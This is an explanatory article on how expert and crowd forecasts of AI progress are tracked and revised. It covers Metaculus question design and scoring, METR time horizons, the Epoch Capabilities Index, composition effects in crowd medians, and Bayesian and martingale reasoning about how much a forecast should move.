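# Scoreboards and living forecasts: tracking how expert estimates about AI change with evidence

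## What are scoreboards and living forecasts, and how do they differ from one-off predictions?

A living forecast is a prediction that its makers update as evidence arrives, keeping the earlier versions for comparison. A scoreboard is a public list of dated predictions, each marked right, wrong or still open. Forecasters use both to track estimates about artificial intelligence (AI), such as the year AI systems will match human workers. They publish a one-off forecast, by contrast, only once and do not revise it.

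Two forecasts about advanced AI show the difference. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 738 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, lists their median date for human-level AI as 2059 in a review of AI forecasts. From that number alone, a reader cannot tell whether the same people would have answered 2045 or 2080 a few years earlier, or what result would change their minds. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a forecast and later revised it. In 2020, Cotra published a model of how much computation it would take to train an AI system able to transform the economy, with a median date of 2052. Two years later, Cotra moved the median to 2040 and published the reasons for the change.

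A series like Cotra's shows readers what moved the forecaster and by how much, and lets them check later whether the move was in the right direction. Cotra's date moved twelve years earlier for two reasons. Cotra had come to think it more likely that scaling up existing deep-learning systems would be enough for transformative AI, and had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, which brings the date forward even without new evidence. A reader who saw only "2040" couldn't tell how much each reason contributed. Nobody can grade a forecast of 2040 yet, so for now readers have to judge the direction of such moves using questions with nearer deadlines.

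### Four kinds of tool

The most open kind is the crowd question. A forecasting platform posts a question, anyone with an account can enter a probability or a date and change it at any time, and the platform combines the entries into one running figure. Metaculus runs the best-known example, which asks when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI roughly means AI that can do the full range of human mental work. On 11 October 2022, Epoch AI recorded 314 contributors to the question and a median forecast of 2039. Because people join and leave the crowd, the figure can change even when no one has changed their mind, which statisticians call a composition effect.

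A panel survey avoids most of that by asking the same people again. The best-known one on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes results for 264 participants who answered one question twice, nine months apart. Panels are slow to update, though, because their forecasts can change only when the organisers ask again.

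Some forecasters build a model instead. They write down their assumptions, feed in data, and publish a dated revision when either changes. The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, maintains the best-known model. Outsiders can trace a change in the predicted date to the assumption or data behind it. They can also build a simpler version of the model. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has published one based on the AI Futures Project's model, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

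A scoreboard compares past predictions with what happened. No single publisher dominates scoreboards, and some of the best-known forecasters score their own predictions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), for example, Cotra reviewed her predictions from that January and judged the ones about software engineering much too conservative. A scoreboard need not include any current forecasts, but it helps readers judge how much weight to give a forecaster's next one.

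### Probabilities, dates and scores

A probability forecast gives the chance, between 0% and 100%, that an event will happen. When the question is what year the event will happen, the forecaster spreads probability over many possible dates in a distribution. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to have happened as not. Any chance that the event never happens counts toward the late end of the distribution.

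The median is the figure that travels, and it leaves a lot out. These are four of the distributions in Epoch AI's review:

| Forecast | 10% likely by | Median | 90% likely by | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 2029 | 2059 | 2148 | 74% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 2025 | 2039 | 2193 | 83% |
| Cotra's model, 2020 | 2031 | 2052 | after 2100 | 78% |
| Cotra's update, 2022 | 2026 | 2040 | 2077 | 97% |

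Epoch's staff filled some gaps by fitting a curve through the published points, so the outer dates are rough. Even so, the Metaculus crowd and Cotra's update disagree widely about the late dates, although their medians are within a year of each other. The crowd gave a 17% chance to dates after 2100 (or never), while Cotra gave 3%. Cotra's previous estimate for that outcome was 22%, and the drop to 3% is arguably a bigger change than the twelve-year shift in the median.

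The forecasts in the table also do not all concern the same event, so they cannot all be resolved (decided, by rules fixed in advance) in the same way. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, gave dates for a machine that could pass a hostile Turing test. In that test, the judges do their best to unmask the machine, which is compared with a top-5% human who can consult experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its own panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system might pass the Turing test years before it met that standard, so groups with the same view of AI can give median dates a decade apart.

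Forecasts can be graded once their questions resolve. One test is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. About 70% of the events a forecaster gave a 70% chance should have happened. Measuring this takes many resolved questions, which is why Epoch AI's reviewers called Metaculus's general record strong but said its accuracy on long-range AI questions was unclear. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being very informative. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives people little help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella that day.

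The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards a forecaster for telling the days apart. It is the squared error of a probability forecast, summed over both possible outcomes, and lower is better. Let f be the probability the forecaster put on what happened. The error on that outcome is 1 − f. The other outcome had probability 1 − f and did not happen, so the error there is 1 − f as well, and the total is

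2(1 − f)².

Scores run from 0 to 2. A forecaster who said 50% scores 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 whatever happens. One who put 90% on the actual outcome scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. One who put 90% on the wrong outcome gave the actual outcome only 10% and scores 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, so the rule penalizes confident errors severely. Some publications drop the factor of 2, which halves every score, so comparisons across publications have to account for the difference.

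Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50, which is worse. In general, for a belief p and a report q, the expected score is 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 4(q − p), so the minimum is at q = p.

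### The two measurement series

Questions about 2040 will not resolve for a long time. Until then, forecasters update their estimates using measurements of current AI systems, and two series of measurements come up most often.

METR publishes the first, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do well over a hundred self-contained tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards failure on long ones. With t for the human time and h for the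 50% horizon, one can write the curve as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β says how steeply success falls off. At t = h the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter, and a flat curve makes it much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of just 27 minutes. A forecast about "the time horizon" that leaves out the success rate could be off by a factor of ten.

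The measure describes the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the time an AI system can work unattended. The agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. METR looked at GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model completes a random half of all two-hour tasks. The human times are based on someone skilled but new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day.

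On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure in 2025, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. At the newer pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older pace.

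Changes in the series come partly from changes in how METR measures the models. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 without any new models. In March it corrected a statistical mistake. By May few of the tasks were still hard enough to test the top models, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

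In January, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra forecast a higher median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra decided that the forecast had been too low. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is a little above the January median and well within the forecast range. But METR used different tasks for that estimate, so whether the January forecast was good depends partly on which tasks count under the resolution rule.

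How far METR's time horizon applies to ordinary work is a separate dispute. The new METR study also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of real internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. On that work the 50% point would fall at around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Both measures are rising steeply, but a forecaster would need to justify using the level of one to estimate the other.

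Forecasters still rely on the series because they have no better one. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this description while criticising the chart's influence.

The other series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI built it because a single benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a score, stops being informative once the top models solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes "stitching" nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale. Suppose models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one. B's two results show how much harder the second test is, so A and C can be placed on one scale although they never took the same test. Epoch set the units by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from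 June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two. An ECI point therefore can't be converted into hours or jobs, which is the ECI's main disadvantage compared with the time horizon.

According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record on its release on 9 November 2026, scoring 174, up from the previous high of 169. Growth of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 would have brought the top score to only about 168 by that day, so the model arrived five or six months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and her colleagues caution that it is one data point. Eight days later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly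 tied the record. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both models on tasks from Epoch's own staff, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

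## How is a forecast dashboard built?

A forecast dashboard is a page that shows the current value of one or more forecasts and how they have changed over time. To build one, someone has to write a question, collect forecasts, combine them into a single figure, draw a chart and keep the old values. Choices at any of these steps can move the line on the chart even when nobody has changed their mind about AI. Metaculus, a crowd-forecasting platform, publishes detailed rules for most of these steps.

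### Writing the question

Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question. Two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the country had collapsed. Metaculus suggests asking instead what score the US will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. That question is much narrower, but anyone will be able to look up the answer.

For a yes/no question, forecasters enter a single probability. For a question about a number or a date, they draw a distribution over a range. If the question leaves the end of the range open, they can put some probability beyond it. Each question has a closing date, after which nobody can forecast, and a resolution date, which may come much later.

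Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve a question, and they read the written criteria much as a court reads a contract. If it remains unclear what happened, they resolve the question as ambiguous. If the events are clear but the criteria don't cover them, or one of the question's assumptions has failed, they annul it. Nobody gets a score in either case.

Questions about AI seem especially likely to be annulled, because many depend on benchmarks, which change. For example, METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, which would have made any question about "METR's time horizon" ambiguous if it didn't specify a version. Careful authors state what happens if the source changes or disappears. If they don't, Metaculus's administrators look for the closest working substitute.

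Administrators sometimes clarify a question after it opens. They prefer to do this early, while people can still adjust their forecasts with little effect on their scores, because a late edit can ruin the score of someone who interpreted the old wording reasonably. An edit can also cause a shift in the charted forecast as forecasters respond to the new wording.

One of Metaculus's AGI questions has changed its title since Anthony (2020), the user who wrote it, opened it on 18 January 2020. An early version was titled *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, while the current title refers to a "weakly general" AI system. Anyone who finds a Metaculus "AGI forecast" from early 2020 should therefore check which question it came from. To meet the criteria, a single system has to pass a Turing test, do well on a language-understanding test and a school mathematics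 exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The date that counts is when the system first became public, even if the vote comes much later.

In August 2020 Metaculus opened a stricter question, about the first "general AI system", with four conditions. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the platform Manifold. It must also have robotics good enough to assemble a model car from written instructions, get high marks on exam questions in many subjects, and correctly solve programming problems like those in job interviews.

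At the end of October 2025, the crowd's median date was October 2027 for the weaker question and June 2033 for the stricter one. Many of the same people presumably answered both questions, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference in wording.

### Collecting and combining forecasts

A forecast on Metaculus stands until the forecaster changes or withdraws it. Forecasters who review an old forecast and still agree with it can reaffirm it, which gives it a new date. For a while after a question opens, the platform hides the crowd's forecast so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later ones.

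Prediction markets instead collect forecasts through trades. On Manifold, which uses play money, and Kalshi, which uses real money, traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as the probability. Traders who think the price is too low buy shares, which pushes it up. The price moves with each trade, so a market needs no separate rule for old forecasts. Metaculus asks people for probabilities directly and combines them by formula, and its *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that Metaculus is not a market.

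Forecasts can also come from AI systems. These now equal or beat top human forecasters on standard questions, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, though how well the skill carries over to other kinds of question is still open. Richard Hanania, who tried Metaculus's new Autocast tool with the company's director of product, writes in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* that people can use it to forecast basically any question they want. A dashboard's operator could use such tools to update every forecast daily without waiting for volunteers. However, Metaculus leaves bots out of its crowd figures by default, and adding them partway through a question would change who is answering it.

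Metaculus combines the human forecasts by taking a median that gives recent ones more weight. Suppose five people forecast a yes/no question at 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%, in that order. The ordinary median is 40%. With made-up weights of 1 for the oldest forecast, 2 for the next, and so on up to 5 for the newest, the total weight is 15. The weighted median is the forecast at which the running total, added from the lowest forecast up, passes half of that, or 7.5. The running total is 6 at 40% and 10 at 60%, so the weighted median is 60%.

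The two latest forecasters have raised the crowd's figure by 20 points without the others having to update their forecasts. If the newest had entered 99% instead of 70%, the figure would still be 60%, which makes a median a sensible choice for a site that anyone can join. The drawback is that people who return often influence the figure more than people who forecast once and leave. On an AGI question, the regulars may well follow AI closely and hold stronger views about it than most people.

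More elaborate weighting has not helped much. For some years Metaculus also calculated a weighted figure, using a statistical model to weight and calibrate each forecaster. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, against 0.108 for the ordinary crowd figure. Metaculus retired the weighted figure in November 2024.

### Scores that reward early revision

A crowd forecast becomes outdated if forecasters stop updating their estimates. Metaculus therefore averages each forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open, which it says gives people a reason to update.

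Take a yes/no question that is open for 90 days and resolves yes. A forecaster starts at 50% and moves to 90% on day 60. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, each day at 50% scores 0.5 and each day at 90% scores 0.02. The average is

(60 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.02) / 90 = 0.34.

If the forecaster had made the same move on day 30, the average would have been

(30 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.02) / 90 = 0.18.

A rule that looked only at the final forecast would give 0.02 in both cases, and the forecaster would have no reason to hurry.

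Metaculus itself uses scores based on logarithms, partly because they are more sensitive to forecasts below 10% or above 90%. The simplest is the Baseline score in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, where higher is better. On a yes/no question, with p for the probability the forecaster put on what happened, it works out as

100 × (1 + log₂ p).

A forecast of 50% scores 0, and complete certainty in the right answer would score 100. A forecast of 90% scores +85 if the event happens and −232 if it does not. In the 90-day example, the forecaster ends with +28 after changing the forecast on day 60, or +57 after changing it on day 30.

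Moving early also loses more points when the forecaster is wrong. If the question had resolved no, the forecaster would have scored −77 after the late move and −155 after the early one. But if the 90% is well founded, the expected score is 0.9 × 85 − 0.1 × 232, or about +53, for each day at 90%, against 0 for each day at 50%, so waiting loses points on average.

Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over every scheduled day of a question, counting days before their first forecast and after an early resolution as 0. For example, the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 could resolve early as yes if there is a landing, but it can't resolve as no until the deadline. Counting the remaining days as 0 stops forecasters from gaining an unfair advantage by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Otherwise, an early yes would leave only their confident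 days in the average, while after a no, the low forecasts near the end would partly offset the earlier high ones.

The same rule makes the incentive to revise forecasts weakest on AGI questions, the ones AI dashboards feature most. The stricter AGI question is scheduled to close in December 2199, about 179 years after it opened. If it resolves in 2035, only 15 of those years will carry a score other than zero, and a forecaster who had averaged +100 until then would finish with about +8. Keeping a forecast up to date throughout 2026 affects only about half a percent of the final average, so forecasters who care about points can gain more by spending their time on other questions.

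Metaculus also has spot scores, which are based only on the forecast standing at one moment. For the "weakly general" question, that moment was 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened, so later revisions can't affect the score.

### When the crowd changes and opinions do not

An example from Metaculus shows how a crowd's median forecast can change when someone withdraws, even if the remaining forecasters don't change theirs. Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the median is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the median drops to 50%, halfway between the other two forecasts.

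With dates the effect can be much larger. Suppose five forecasters give 2030, 2032, 2040, 2045 and 2050 as the year AGI will arrive. The median is 2040. A year later the last two no longer answer and the others repeat their estimates, so the median falls to 2032. The whole eight-year shift is a composition effect, but a reader who saw it on a chart would naturally look for the news that caused it.

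When forecasters stop participating on Metaculus, their last forecasts still count toward the median. Those forecasts lose weight as newer ones arrive, so the forecasters' influence fades gradually instead of ending when they leave.

The two kinds of change can be hard to tell apart, as the record of the stricter AGI question shows. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covers much of the question's history. Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of the question's page from 15 March 2026.

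| Date of reading | Median | 25% likely by | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | – | 80,000 Hours |
| October 2022 | 2039 | – | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | 2031 | 2027 | 80,000 Hours |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 | Anthony's question page |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 2029 | 80,000 Hours |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | – | Longterm Wiki |

The median moved almost four decades earlier in about four years, then slightly later. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes the same swing in the wider AI world. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, made early dates popular at the start of 2025, but forecasts moved later again in the second half of the year. According to jdinkla's *Timeline*, an online list of AGI predictions, the Metaculus median went from July 2031 to November 2033 during this later shift.

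The question had 314 contributors in October 2022, when the median was 2039, and about 1,800 three years later, when it was 2033. At least four in five of the later contributors were therefore new, and the median gives more weight to newer entries. Some of the change could be due to newcomers who had always expected AGI early. This probably doesn't explain all of it, since individual forecasters such as Cotra also moved to earlier dates, but the chart alone can't separate the two effects.

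### Merging several questions into one line

Goodheart Labs runs the AGI Timelines Dashboard, which combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi. According to jdinkla, its forecast date for AGI on 23 May 2026 was 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043. Jdinkla says the dashboard has no single clear definition of AGI, because it draws on differently worded questions, including Metaculus-style AGI questions and markets on a Turing test.

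Under those wordings, "AGI" can mean quite different machines:

- **Turing-test markets:** a system that expert judges can't tell from a human in conversation. It need not be able to do anything else.
- **Metaculus's "weakly general" question:** one system that passes a Turing test and also does well on a few set tasks, none of which involves a robot.
- **Metaculus's "general AI" question:** one system that passes the longer test and also does well at robotics, exams and programming.

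A program that could do any office job but couldn't control a robot would leave the last of these questions open. A system that converses very well but programs poorly might settle a Turing-test market years earlier. 80,000 Hours calls the "general AI" definition "not great".

Merging several groups' distributions gives a reasonable summary of their combined beliefs when they forecast the same event, but the result is harder to interpret when the events differ. Suppose everyone agrees that a system meeting a weak definition of AGI has a 90% chance of existing by 2030, and one meeting a stricter definition has a 10% chance. The average is 50%, so merging the two forecasts with equal weight gives a median of 2030, even though nobody gives either system a 50% chance by then. The merged median is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived if the definition is chosen by a coin toss.

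Such a line can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose the weaker system arrives in 2028 and the operator removes its resolved question from the merge. Only the stricter question remains, with a median of, say, 2034, so the chart shows AGI four years further away just after AI has passed a milestone. An operator can avoid this by keeping resolved questions in the merge at their actual dates, though the line still has its coin-toss meaning.

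The merged line is more useful for showing direction than for giving a date. If the set of questions stays fixed and the forecasts for all of them move earlier, the combined median will move earlier too, regardless of what it represents. The separate lines are more useful for readers who want a date for a particular kind of AI.

Platforms also differ in which summary they display. Metaculus shows the median forecast, while Manifold shows an "expected" date, which is the mean. Manifold's copy of the "general AI" question gives 2036. Very late forecasts pull the mean up more than the median. For example, five forecasts of 2028, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2090 have a median of 2032 and a mean of 2044. An operator who put Manifold's mean next to Metaculus's median would therefore show a disagreement even if the two crowds had identical beliefs.

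### Guarding against false movement

The most direct protection against composition effects is a matched sample, which includes only the people who answered both times. In the five-forecaster example, the three who stayed had a median of 2032 in both years, so the measured change is zero. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* uses this design. Its chart follows named forecasters, including Cotra, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis, from about 2023 to April 2026, with a median and a rough interval for each date. However, one of its lines is the Metaculus crowd, whose membership changes.

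Matched samples have their own bias. FutureSearch could include only people who had published two or more precise forecasts, and people may be more likely to publish again when their view has changed. The matched group can also be unrepresentative, like the three people in the example, who expected AGI earlier than the full group did. A good dashboard would therefore use the matched group to show how forecasts have changed and the full group to show current forecasts.

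To deal with stale forecasts, an operator can have them expire after, say, a year unless the forecasters reaffirm them. That keeps a 2022 opinion out of a 2026 median, but it can also create a composition effect. If the forecasters who said 2045 and 2050 let their entries lapse, the median falls to 2032 on the day they expire. Metaculus instead gradually reduces the weight of older forecasts, which avoids the sudden jump but keeps some very old opinions in the figure. Either way, it would help to display how many forecasts are less than a year old.

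Keeping old versions lets readers check for these problems later. Metaculus leaves the crowd's earlier forecasts unchanged when someone withdraws. In its example, the figure for the days before Bailey left stays at 60%. A log should also record changes to the questions. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counted 12 predictions in its 15 August 2026 issue and 11 in its 4 September issue. Five were settled in each, so the number of open predictions fell from seven to six. The publisher might have merged two entries or dropped one for good reason, but readers can't tell which from the totals alone. A hit rate is less informative if open predictions can disappear without explanation, because a publisher could remove the ones that were about to fail.

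For model-based forecasts, the log must also cover the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project added new ways of estimating when AI will automate coding, and that its dates became only slightly earlier. The update came out late partly because the model changes had to be documented. Without that documentation, a reader could easily mistake the effect of a new method for the effect of new evidence, or the reverse.

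Finally, a dashboard can show the whole distribution instead of a single year. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 when 1,499 people had forecast, and the middle half of the probability ran from October 2026 to April 2038. By the end of October 2025, the median was about three years later. The early end of the range had moved two years, to October 2028, and the late end seven years, to June 2045. A chart of medians would show a modest delay and miss most of the increase in uncertainty.

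The shape of the curve can also carry information that a single median date leaves out. *Forecasting AGI* uses a cumulative curve from Manifold, on which the probability of AGI rises quickly at first and more slowly after 2029. The post gives two explanations for the slowdown. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, it may be harder to build than people expected, and governments will have had more time to agree on regulation or even a pause. The slowdown would matter to someone planning for the 2030s.

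## How much should an estimate move when new evidence arrives?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. To update, a forecaster multiplies the odds by a ratio that measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false).

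Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will be able to do a certain job by 2030. A new model then passes a difficult test, and the forecaster thinks a pass is three times as likely if the forecast will come true as if it won't. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 4 by three gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

The same evidence should move forecasters by different amounts if they started with different estimates. If evidence from a new AI model triples the odds of an outcome, a forecaster who started at 50% should go to 75%, and one who started at 1% should go to about 3%.

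The hard part is choosing the ratio, which the rule doesn't supply. Models that pass one coding test usually pass similar ones, so a second pass is much weaker evidence than the first and deserves a ratio closer to one. Multiplying by three again would give odds of 9 to 4, or 69%, which is too high. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) used a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets, and found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone who follows every AI release and benchmark score sees a lot of weak evidence, and may therefore change their estimate too much.

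### The martingale property

Before the test, the forecaster can work out what each result would do to the 20% estimate. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, with the claim true in 20 of them. The model passes the test in 12 of those 20 and in 16 of the other 80, which makes a pass three times likelier if the claim is true. It therefore passes in 28 futures, and the claim is true in 12 of them, or 43%. It fails in 72 futures, and the claim is true in 8 of them, or 11%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, is

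0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11% = 20%.

A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, which is called the martingale property. If they give a claim a 20% chance today, the estimates they expect to hold after seeing new evidence must average 20%, because sorting the possible futures into two groups by what the evidence shows doesn't change the number in which the claim is true. A forecaster who expected to be at 30% next month, on average, would already have a reason to say 30% today.

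A forecaster who would raise an estimate after a pass must be willing to lower it after a fail. If the forecaster planned to go up to 43% after a pass but stay at 20% after a fail, the average, weighted by the chance of each result, would be 26%, so today's 20% would be too low.

The property applies to the forecast but not necessarily to the data behind it, which can be quite predictable. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the 1988 US presidential race. In July of that year, a well-informed political scientist could expect the polls to shift towards George H. W. Bush, and a good forecast should already have included that shift. Similarly, Epoch AI's capabilities index has been rising by about 14 points a year. A forecaster who already assumes that this will continue should barely change their estimate when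 a new model's score is on the trend, because only the gap between the score and the trend is new information.

### Why a steady drift can still be rational

Some forecasts drift in one direction for months, and it is tempting to conclude that the forecasters were slow. A question with a deadline shows why they may not have been. Suppose an AI milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't already arrived. At the start of 2027, the chance that it will arrive by the end of 2031 is one minus the chance of five quiet years:

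1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

If the event doesn't happen in 2027, four years are left, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%. The table shows how the chance changes if the following years also pass without it.

| Start of | Chance of arrival by the end of 2031 | Median year of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 41% | 2033 |
| 2028 | 34% | 2034 |
| 2029 | 27% | 2035 |
| 2030 | 19% | 2036 |
| 2031 | 10% | 2037 |

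At the start of 2027, the forecaster can be 90% sure that next year's figure will be lower. The forecast still has the martingale property, because there is also a 10% chance that the milestone arrives and the figure jumps to 100%:

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 34% = 41%.

The likely fall of about 7 points and the unlikely rise of 59 points balance when weighted by their probabilities. In 59% of cases, the forecast will fall every year until it reaches zero, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

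Asking for a date instead doesn't remove the drift. With a constant yearly chance, the median wait is the same after a quiet year as before it, so the median date moves a year later. The martingale property holds for means but not for medians. The mean date in this example is 2036. It becomes 2037 after a quiet 2027, or 2027 if the milestone arrives, which averages out at 2036. The median starts at 2033, and the same calculation gives 0.9 × 2034 + 0.1 × 2027 = 2033.3. A rational forecaster should therefore expect the median to move about four months later over the year.

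Real forecasters don't know the yearly chance, so a quiet year is also evidence about it. If a forecaster thinks the chance is equally likely to be 20% or 5% a year, a quiet year should shift their belief toward 5%, because quiet years are more likely at that rate. Their median date should then move about a year and a half later. A forecaster who expects the yearly chance to rise steeply, because AI is improving fast, should move their median date by less than a year.

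This gives a rough way to read a chart of AGI dates. In 2025, the median on Metaculus's stricter AGI question moved from July 2031 to November 2033, a shift of 28 months. If the chance of AGI arriving were the same every year, a year passing without it would explain at most twelve months of that shift. The rest must have come from new evidence, changed assumptions or a change in who was forecasting. The passage of time without AGI can't explain any of the earlier move from about 2070 to 2031, because it can only push the date later.

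Steady drift also occurs on questions where time doesn't matter. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance expects to end up at 100% four times out of five, so the forecast will usually rise along the way. For example, the forecaster might have a 75% chance of being at 83% next month and a 25% chance of being at 71%. The average is still 80%, but a rise is three times as likely as a fall. If the event happens, a chart of the forecast may well show one small rise after another.

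A predictable drift is therefore only weak evidence that a forecaster is irrational. It is some evidence, because slow updaters drift too. If slow updaters were twice as likely as good ones to show a steady drift, seeing one would raise a 50% suspicion that a forecaster updates too slowly to 67%. Calibration is a better check, given enough resolved questions. Events to which a slow updater gives 80% will happen more than 80% of the time, and the gap should be larger in later forecasts than in first ones, because unused evidence accumulates.

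Being ahead of the crowd is also weak evidence of skill. Suppose the crowd gives 80% to each of ten events, and one forecaster gives 95%. Eight of the events happen, as the crowd's estimates implied. In those eight cases, the crowd will have moved towards the forecaster, who will seem to have known earlier. Yet the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.365, worse than the crowd's 0.32, because the score penalises confident misses heavily.

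### How much movement is too much?

The martingale property also limits how much a forecast should move in total, whatever the evidence was. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. It measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability, so uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be growing more certain.

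The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast moves from p to q, the squared move minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

By the martingale property, q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The same holds for each later step, and so for the whole series. No uncertainty is left once the question resolves, so a forecaster who starts at p should expect the squared changes in the estimate to total p(1 − p).

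Take a forecast that starts at 30%. The expected total is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose it then runs 30%, 50%, 40%, 70%, 100%. The changes are 20, −10, 30 and 30 points, and the squares add up to

0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.23.

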